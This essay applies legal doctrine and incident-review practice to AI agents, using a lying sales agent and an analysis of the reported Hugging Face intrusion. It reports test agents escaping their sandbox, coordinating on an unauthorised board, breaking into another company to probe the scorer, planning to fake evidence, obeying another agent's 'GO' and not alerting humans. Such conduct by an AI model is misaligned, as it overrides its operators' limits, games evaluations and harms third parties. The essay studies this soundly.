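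Many countries now also set a minimum age of criminal responsibility, below which courts consider neither intent nor moral understanding. In England and Wales it is ten, so a nine-year-old who carefully planned a theft and knew it was wrong can't be guilty of it. AI agents are currently in a similar position, because no criminal court can convict one, whatever tests show about its intentions or moral understanding.

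Companies are the opposite case, because the law attributes intent to them without asking about their moral understanding. American federal courts have been able to convict companies of crimes of intent since at least 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a railway. Gervais and Nay describe how courts sometimes treat an employee's state of mind as the company's own. Courts may also add up what several employees know. If one clerk at the shop knows that a batch of heaters has faulty wiring and another knows that the batch is on sale, the shop may count as knowing both, even though no single employee does.

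Nobody asks whether the shop itself, rather than its staff, understands why it is wrong to sell a dangerous heater. That is tolerable because people inside a company can understand this and change how the company behaves. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan makes the related point that legal persons of many kinds, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, all act through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person. The analogy with companies therefore supports attributing intent to something without a mind only where there is also someone to hold to account.

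### Should the law attribute intent to an AI agent?

An AI agent is not a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the law treats AI as property, so nobody can sue it, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying it personhood. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that we have no way to hold an agent accountable if it has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

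Most legal proposals instead try to hold the people behind the agent responsible. The proposals differ in how much they depend on facts about the agent itself.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if liability depends on intent, and programs have none in the human sense, companies could escape liability by replacing employees with programs. They propose two remedies that the law already uses for people and organisations. One is to ascribe intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Those who design, maintain and deploy a program would have to take reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly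 or recklessly.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law often considers people's states of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet about public figures for fear of making an honest mistake. A program has no political liberty to protect and doesn't fear being sued. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin think it should be compared to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist.

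This argument is convincing about the program but less so about its developer, which can fear being sued. A company liable for every careless falsehood might train its model to say nothing about politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply to a version of this worry by noting that the law doesn't protect malicious lies for the sake of people who want to hear them. But that reply doesn't address readers who would lose true and useful answers.

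Neither remedy depends on moral understanding, and ascribed intent also loses much of the information about actual intent. Because the burn was a foreseeable consequence of calling the heater safe, the law would presume that the agent intended it, although by the behavioural tests the agent intended only to make the sale. An agent that had read a mistaken inspection report might also count as intending the burn, if a reasonable seller would have foreseen the danger. These presumptions are harmless if they are used only to decide who pays, but they would be misleading as a description of what happened.

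Mukherjee and Chang look more closely at the agent. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material to write it. The user didn't ask for any copying, and none of the AIs can be sued. To work out which people are at fault, Mukherjee and Chang propose examining three features of an AI system:

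- goal-directedness, as a proxy for intent;
- predictive processing, as a proxy for foresight;
- safety architecture, as a proxy for a standard of care.

A court would then place these features in a causal diagram linking the developer, the companies that adapted or deployed the system, and the user. The court would use it to trace the agent's behaviour back to the human choices that shaped it, such as what to train it to pursue.

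In the heater case, this method would show that the agent was pursuing sales, but it has no proxy for moral understanding. Safety architecture comes closest, but it concerns the precautions that people built in. A filter that stops the agent from ever writing "safe" would be such a precaution, and it would work even if the agent had no idea what is wrong with lying.

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never depended only on a person's actual state of mind. In a Virginia case, a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to the sale because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. So a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

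They also tested whether an agent behaves in ways that courts take as signs of purpose. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web service while the researchers caused failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. It rarely just repeated a command that had failed, and never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is reasonable evidence of persistence, but the goal was harmless and came from the instructions, so the trials didn't test whether an agent would choose a wrongful means by itself. In a second experiment, however, two agents negotiated a software licence and used deception to get better terms.

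Gervais and Nay use the results to argue about the responsibility of people rather than to punish the agent, which they think can't be blamed in a morally meaningful way. The more evidence there is that agents pursue their goals by deceiving others, the harder it is for a company to say that it was unaware of the risk. A company that carried on despite that evidence might be reckless rather than merely negligent. If it avoided testing the agent to avoid finding out, a court could invoke wilful blindness, which treats deliberately refusing to learn something as equivalent to knowing it. Legislatures could also make it an offence to deploy an inadequately controlled agent in a dangerous setting, even if nobody has been hurt.

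Moral understanding plays a small part in one old doctrine that both articles mention. A person who gets a child to steal for him is guilty of the theft himself, because the child is an "innocent agent". If an employee told the sales agent to defraud customers, the law could treat the agent the same way. But the doctrine was made for people who use someone else to commit their own crime, so it doesn't help when nobody ordered the lie.

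*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents that obey human laws themselves. An agent that reliably avoided fraud would have to recognise new kinds of fraud, so it would need some of the abilities that make up moral understanding. But it would need to recognise legal wrong rather than moral wrong, as in the 16 states where the test is whether a defendant knew that his act was illegal. Legal and moral wrong usually coincide, but an agent that only avoided breaking the law could still mislead customers wherever the law allowed it.

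### Suing the shop in California

The buyer probably cares more about who will pay for her treatment than about criminal law. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has limited the shop's possible defences since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The shop therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent thought of the lie on its own. But California Civil Code section 1714.46 allows other defenses, including ones based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities. The shop could argue that the buyer never read the reply, that no reasonable shop would have expected such a lie, or that the heater's manufacturer should bear most of the cost.

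The law began as a bill, AB 316. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *AB 316* (2025), mentions a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that didn't exist. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that it was "just a part of Air Canada's website". The committee wanted to rule out similar arguments in California, although it knew of no case there where anyone had tried one.

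TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would impose strict liability (liability without fault) and exclude arguments about foreseeability. The committee answered that the bill removed one defence and left the grounds for liability unchanged. The final text supports the committee, since it expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Much of the responsibility gap argument therefore remains available, because the shop can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, even though it can't use "the agent did it" as a defence.

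The section also does little to help a buyer whose claim depends on intent. Under California law, a person who wilfully deceives someone, intending to make her act on the falsehood, must pay for the resulting damage. The buyer could try to sue the shop for deceit, which might bring her more money than a negligence claim because courts can award punitive damages for some intentional wrongs. But nobody at the shop meant to deceive her, and taking away a defence doesn't supply the intent she has to prove. The committee asked how claims such as fraud and discrimination would work when an AI is the source of the harm, but left the question open.

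A court has at least two ways to fill the gap. It could treat the agent like an employee, whose employer is usually liable for wrongs done at work, and accept behavioural evidence that the agent lied to make the sale. Or it could follow Ayres and Balkin and presume the intention. The shop might reasonably object to this presumption if the agent had only repeated a mistaken report. Relying on evidence of what the agent was doing would be fairer to both sides. The buyer wouldn't have to show in either case that the agent knew lying was wrong, just as she wouldn't have to show this about a human assistant.

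### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in leaving out states of mind. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, let alone that anyone intended the harm.

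A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must take into account a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. Manufacturers must therefore guard against unpredictable behaviour, which does not automatically excuse them. If a system is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its effect, a court can presume either one once she shows it is likely. Manufacturers keep some defences, and in most cases they can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

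For the heater buyer, the obvious defective product is the heater, and its manufacturer would have to pay whether or not the sales agent was honest. A claim over the lie itself would be harder, because the rules apply mainly to those who make and supply products, and a shop that merely uses an AI agent hasn't manufactured it. Under the directive, information also isn't a product, so courts may have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or only bad information. The case would be much simpler if the agent had operated the heater and let it overheat.

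### Looking for a programmer's knowledge

A court sometimes has to ask what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to ask this about contracts that two computer programs had made with each other.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written by a Mr Boonen. He had set the program to offer ether, a digital currency, at 10 bitcoin per unit if there were hardly any other orders on the exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine created that situation. The exchange's software then bought ether from B2C2 on behalf of some customers, at about 250 times the normal price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

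Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets a court set aside a contract if one side was mistaken and the other knew this and took advantage. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, asking whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and in order to exploit such a mistake. It found that he had not, so Quoine lost on this point.

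Two details of the ruling matter for AI agents. The judges said it would have been enough for the programmer to have foreseen this type of mistake, even if he hadn't predicted this particular one. They also considered anything that he or the person running the program learned between the writing of the code and the trades. Someone who discovered the problem and let the program keep running in order to profit could not have pleaded ignorance.

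However, the programs in the case were deterministic. *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that such a program always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop responses of its own. It therefore makes sense to look for the reasons for its behaviour in the mind of the person who wrote it. A language model that answers questions about heaters is different, because nobody wrote the lie or a rule that produces it. If a court looked only at what the developer knew about that one reply, it would find that the developer knew nothing about it.

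The two details are more useful. The developer may well have known that models like this one sometimes deceive people to reach a goal, and the shop may have read earlier conversations in which the agent did so. Either would count as knowing about the type of wrong if courts extended the Singapore approach to systems that learn. Courts could also ask less about what anyone knew. According to the Singapore Law Review's *algorithmic contracts*, Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked whether the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. That test works equally well for a program whose behaviour nobody planned.

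### Should liability ignore both questions?

Many lawyers think civil liability for AI should depend on neither what the agent intended nor what it understood. The buyer's treatment costs the same whether the agent lied or made a mistake. A shop also shouldn't owe its customers less care because it replaced an assistant with software, which is one of Ayres and Balkin's main concerns. The companies also hold most of the evidence about how an agent works. If the buyer had to prove what the agent intended, she would need access to its records and money for expert witnesses, and the shop could use the uncertainty to delay paying her.

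The law also works by giving people reasons to behave differently. Rajagopalan says that AI "can act intelligently, but only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". An agent could in principle take account of a penalty, as Claude Opus 5 seemed to when it reasoned about ignoring refund requests, but the money at risk would be its owner's. The effective approach is to make the owner pay and let the owner decide how to change the agent.

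But an award of damages doesn't show what needs to change. If the agent trusted a mistaken inspection report, the shop should correct its reports. If the agent lied, better reports could make things worse, because it would know about more faults it had a reason to hide. A company that expects to pay for future injuries has its own reason to find out which happened. That reason is weaker when the lies are small or the victims never discover them, since few such cases reach a court.

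A law that covers only injuries also leaves out the deception, which wronged the buyer separately from the burn. She might want a court to recognize that wrong. Claims for deceit exist partly for this purpose, and they would no longer serve it if the law treated every false answer from an AI agent as a product fault.

Courts can use evidence about the agent without ruling on whether it had intent or moral understanding. Suppose the agent admits the fault in reruns of the conversation whenever the sale is already certain. That would suggest that something in its training or instructions rewards lying, which bears on whether the developer or the shop took reasonable care. If the shop also knew that the agent couldn't recognise unfamiliar kinds of deception but let it answer safety questions anyway, the buyer would have a stronger case that the shop was reckless.

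Developers would also present an agent's good answers to moral questions as proof that they had taken care. Courts should be wary of this, because a model can call an act unethical and do it anyway.

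## Can incident reviews record intent and moral understanding separately?

The people who run the sales agent need to know why it called the heater safe, even if a court doesn't, and an incident review is meant to find out. Such reviews have a long history in aviation, where the rules keep them separate from the question of who is to blame.

### Investigating without blame

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under these rules, investigators look into an accident only to prevent further ones. Courts and employers can still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings.

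One reason for the rule is that pilots and mechanics are more willing to report their own mistakes if nobody will use the reports to punish them. Another is that blame can end an investigation too early. Investigators who conclude that a mechanic was careless may never notice that two different parts fit the same socket, so the next mechanic can make the same mistake.

The first reason can apply to AI agents too. An agent has no job to lose, but training can have a similar effect to punishment, as with the OpenAI model that learned to stop mentioning its cheating. The companies that hold the records also have lawsuits and lost customers to worry about.

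Intent still matters when reviewers set blame aside. The psychologist James Reason (2000) argued that a culture in which people report errors depends on a "just culture", where everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. Many organisations have adapted his earlier decision tree for drawing that line. Under Vietnam Airlines' guidance, reviewers apply the tree separately to each unsafe act and start by considering whether the person intended both the act and its consequences. If so, the matter may be criminal. The University of Maryland Medical System's version for hospital staff (UMMS, 2020) also covers whether the action was deliberate and whether the person meant to cause harm.

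The lying sales agent meant to give a false answer but didn't mean to burn anyone, so its act wouldn't fall into the worst category. A reviewer would also look at the rules it broke. The Finnish transport regulator Traficom derived a chart from Reason's, and reviewers using it consider whether the procedures and instructions were available, functional, appropriate and understandable. If they were, breaking them may be reckless. If not, the violation is "system induced", and the organisation has something to fix. Reviewers also compare the person's training and experience with those of their peers.

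The tree therefore covers intent and some knowledge of the rules, but it has no step for moral understanding. Employers can normally assume that nurses and pilots understand why endangering people is wrong, so the omission is reasonable for them, but nobody can make that assumption about an AI agent.

### What AI incident schemes record

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions, categories and reporting rules that governments and independent groups use for AI incidents. Several official definitions depend on harm alone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" by results such as a death or serious harm to property.

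Such a definition leaves out much of the evidence about intent. If the sales agent lies about the heater but the buyer doesn't buy it, nobody gets hurt, yet the lie is just as deliberate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses, so it can include more cases like this.

Three other schemes come closer to recording what an agent was trying to do. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has a causal taxonomy that researchers also use to sort real incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to trace the causes of incidents. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, lists the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

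| Scheme | Whose intent it covers | Moral knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody's | No entry |
| MIT causal taxonomy | That of whoever or whatever caused the harm, human or AI | No entry |
| Ezell and colleagues | Mainly people's, through the task they intended the agent to do | No separate category |
| SB 53 | The model's, in one clause on deception | No entry |

The MIT taxonomy classifies each case by entity, intentionality and timing, so a reviewer can record that an AI caused harm on purpose. But in the 2024 version, harm counts as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it was unexpected. This merges intent with foresight, so a burn that the lying agent merely expected would count as intentional. A reviewer who picks a single value for intentionality also can't record that the agent meant to deceive the buyer but the shop didn't.

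Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, and contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as misleading information or a faulty tool. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts that lead it to fail at its "intended task". "Intended" here refers to the intention of the people who set the task. A mistake about the wiring fits this definition. A lie that closes the sale fits less well unless the task included being honest, because the agent did what the shop had asked.

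Their framework is more helpful for preserving evidence. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. They also note that a reasoning trace can reveal a plan to cheat. With these records, an investigator could look for both intent and moral knowledge, even if the form had no heading for either.

SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. This clause requires something close to a purpose of the model's own, since the model has to deceive in order to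 subvert. It applies whether or not the model knew that this was wrong. The lie about the heater falls outside the clause because the agent deceived a customer rather than the developer. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York has adopted the same definition.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed a longer list of things to investigate when an agent misbehaves. According to The Decoder, the list includes how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Moral knowledge isn't a separate item, but it can come up when investigators study the agent's reasoning, as it did in METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI.

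### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

About 700 agents took part. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. They were instructed to solve each problem by one specified route and were supposed to work alone. But many had problems that could not be solved that way, and they began to cooperate on an unauthorised message board.

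OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026 and summarised it the same day in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An outside team had spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning traces. Its findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the motive as cheating and says the agents looked online for solutions to their tasks. METR found that most agents were more interested in the scorer, the software that would mark their work. It had AI systems classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

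| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access to shared systems | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

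About 60% of these agents seemed to be mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or earlier records. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so both accounts may be partly right.

For a record of intent, it matters whether an agent broke in to get the answers or to see how the scoring worked so that it could hide how it had got them. Many of the agents broke in for the second reason. They had already worked out the answer that would pass the test, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the answer and passed. The break-in was therefore pointless, but it was still intentional, because the agents thought it would help.

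The agents' behaviour also suggests that they had a purpose. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. As in Ward and colleagues' test of intent, the unauthorised activity was concentrated where the agents had a use for it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because unsolvable tasks probably kept agents reasoning for longer, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to come across the message board.

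### Unintended by whom?

The agents intended to break in. OpenAI's technical report calls their actions "unintended" and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which is true only of OpenAI's own intentions. The blog post similarly describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". If a salesman burgles a competitor's office to meet a target, his employer can truthfully call the burglary unintended, although the salesman did it on purpose.

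"Byproduct" is also misleading if it suggests a side effect, because the break-in was a means of passing the test, just as the lie about the heater was a means of making the sale. Any harm to Hugging Face was more plausibly a side effect, since METR's list of motives doesn't include a wish to hurt the company.

Press reports also shifted between the company's intentions and the agents'. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Fortune (2026) repeated OpenAI's statement that the models weren't malicious, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

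In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked experts whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, did not think it had: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own. He also thought hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

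Most of these statements are compatible. OpenAI may not have wanted the break-in, and perhaps nobody wished Hugging Face harm, but the agents broke in deliberately. If a form had only one field for intent, a reviewer who followed OpenAI's wording would enter "unintentional", while one who looked at the agents' goals would enter "intentional".

### Did the agents recognise a breach?

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found that the agents often wrote that they were. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. These findings contradict a heading in Fortune's article, which said that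 the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's blog post quotes one that called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." But over 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. None alerted a human. METR's search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting one, and one of these agents decided that reporting wasn't its task.

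Most of this is evidence that the agents knew a rule. An agent can write that the user hasn't authorised something without thinking it wrong to do, just as a student can know that an exam doesn't allow notes without thinking it wrong to bring them. Fewer of the published remarks use moral words. METR concludes that the agents realised the attack was "out of scope and unethical", but its evidence that they realised it was out of scope is stronger. A useful record would therefore specify which norm an agent recognised.

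Recognition can also change during an incident. OpenAI's blog post describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing, "GO authorization arrived!"

OpenAI says that the agent forgot its qualms. It may instead have believed that another agent could give it permission, which would be more a mistake about authority than indifference to the rule. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which makes this explanation more plausible. Or the agent may have used the message as a pretext. The agent's words fit all three explanations, but each explanation calls for a different remedy.

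There is less evidence that agents grasped why the attack was wrong. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, using an account it had no right to use. It asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email because the owner probably wouldn't want the contact and because it would amount to social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The first agent then dropped the plan.

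The second agent applied an ethical limit to a tactic its instructions probably didn't mention, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. But it had probably joined the attack. If the email was wrong because the owner hadn't agreed to it, that reason applies at least as strongly to breaking in. The agent may have recognised "social engineering" as a forbidden category without understanding why it was forbidden. Or it may have understood the reason in both cases and acted on it in only one.

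The agents' deception is also hard to classify under SB 53. Many agents planned to fake evidence for the scorer, and they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. Whether the deception counts as subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring" depends partly on whether a scorer is a control. The exception for tests is also open to dispute, because this test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception. The law also requires evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

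### A sample record

An incident form could record intent and moral understanding separately. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which Sidhu and colleagues discuss, already labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and reviewers could grade findings about an agent's state of mind similarly. The example record below covers the agents that joined the attack. OpenAI would need its own record.

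| Entry | Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To pass the test by learning how the scorer worked or by finding solutions. The break-in was a means. | METR's classification of 100 agents; reasoning traces; the concentration on unsolved tasks | High that the break-in was deliberate; moderate about which aim came first |
| Foresight | Some agents saw that they could damage Hugging Face's systems. What they expected to happen to its users is unknown. | A few traces, including one from an agent that avoided shutting down or deleting servers | Low |
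| Recognition of the norm | Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also called it unethical. | METR's check of 10 to 30 transcripts; quotations in OpenAI's blog post | High that some did; low about how many |
| Grasp of reasons | Not established. Some agents applied ethical limits to new tactics, but inconsistently. | The vetoed email | Low |
| Response to the norm | A few agents refused or held back, but most continued. | Over 90% of 533 active agents joined; none alerted a human | High |

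The last entry is needed because an agent can recognise a norm and ignore it. Without that entry, a reader might infer from the agents' conduct that they didn't know the rule, or from their knowledge of the rule that they tried to follow it. The findings also need to allow for differences between agents, because a single verdict on what "the AI" knew would hide the fact that some agents refused.

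Several of the confidence ratings are low because of how METR had to work. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and some of the attackers were copies of that model. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which could make the agents' reasoning look better than it was. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the reasoning traces, so METR had to paraphrase others. A trace can also leave out things that influenced an agent.

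Testing the main model's moral understanding could have made the entry on reasons more informative. But METR had no access to the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible precaution against another break-in. After future incidents, a company could keep the model in a secure setting, without tools, where investigators can question it.

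Separate entries also help in choosing a remedy. If the agents hadn't known that the attack was out of bounds, clearer instructions would be the obvious answer. Many did know, but instructions may still help. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

One explanation is that the agents knew the norm but gave it little weight until their operator stressed it. However, OpenAI changed the surrounding software as well as the instructions, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. OpenAI also plans to reward models for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible, which addresses how agents respond to a norm. It plans to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents too, which would help with the agent that took "GO" for permission.

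### Would such a record mislead people?

Critics could object that the form invites anthropomorphism. A box for "grasp of reasons" suggests that the machine can grasp reasons. Rushed reviewers may fill it in based on one fluent remark from the agent, and newspapers may report the finding without its confidence rating.

The risk is real, but people would still describe the agents in mental terms if the form left out these entries. Journalists and companies had already used "rogue", "malicious" and "didn't know", without confidence ratings, before METR published any findings. The form can also define its entries through behaviour, as Ward and colleagues do for intent, so that a reviewer can record an aim without claiming that the agent is conscious. Reviewers can still answer "not established" in every row.

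The objection about blame is harder to answer. A detailed record of what the agents knew could make them seem responsible for the incident and obscure the company's role. Cal Newport questions describing the model as rogue for a similar reason, and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that culpability depends on the language people choose to describe an incident, so it matters most who decides which behaviour is acceptable.

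OpenAI had a good deal of influence over the investigation's scope and the published report. It and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate, all about the models, their behaviour or the test. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did and thought, but depends mostly on OpenAI and the press for what the company knew.

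The best reply is to require the same entries for the company and have outsiders fill them in. OpenAI's aim was to measure what its models could do, but the important entry is its foresight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert advised that the test run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders handling a later outage didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. An outside investigator would want to know who had been told about it and when.

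The agents' record doesn't excuse the company either. Using Reason's tree, a reviewer would note that many agents couldn't complete the task without breaking their instructions, which is a sign of a system-induced violation. They could have stopped, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. The reviewer would then compare each agent with its peers and find that nearly all of them had joined the attack. In a human workforce, that would suggest a problem with the training or working conditions more than with any one employee. This is even clearer here because the agents were copies of two models that OpenAI had trained.
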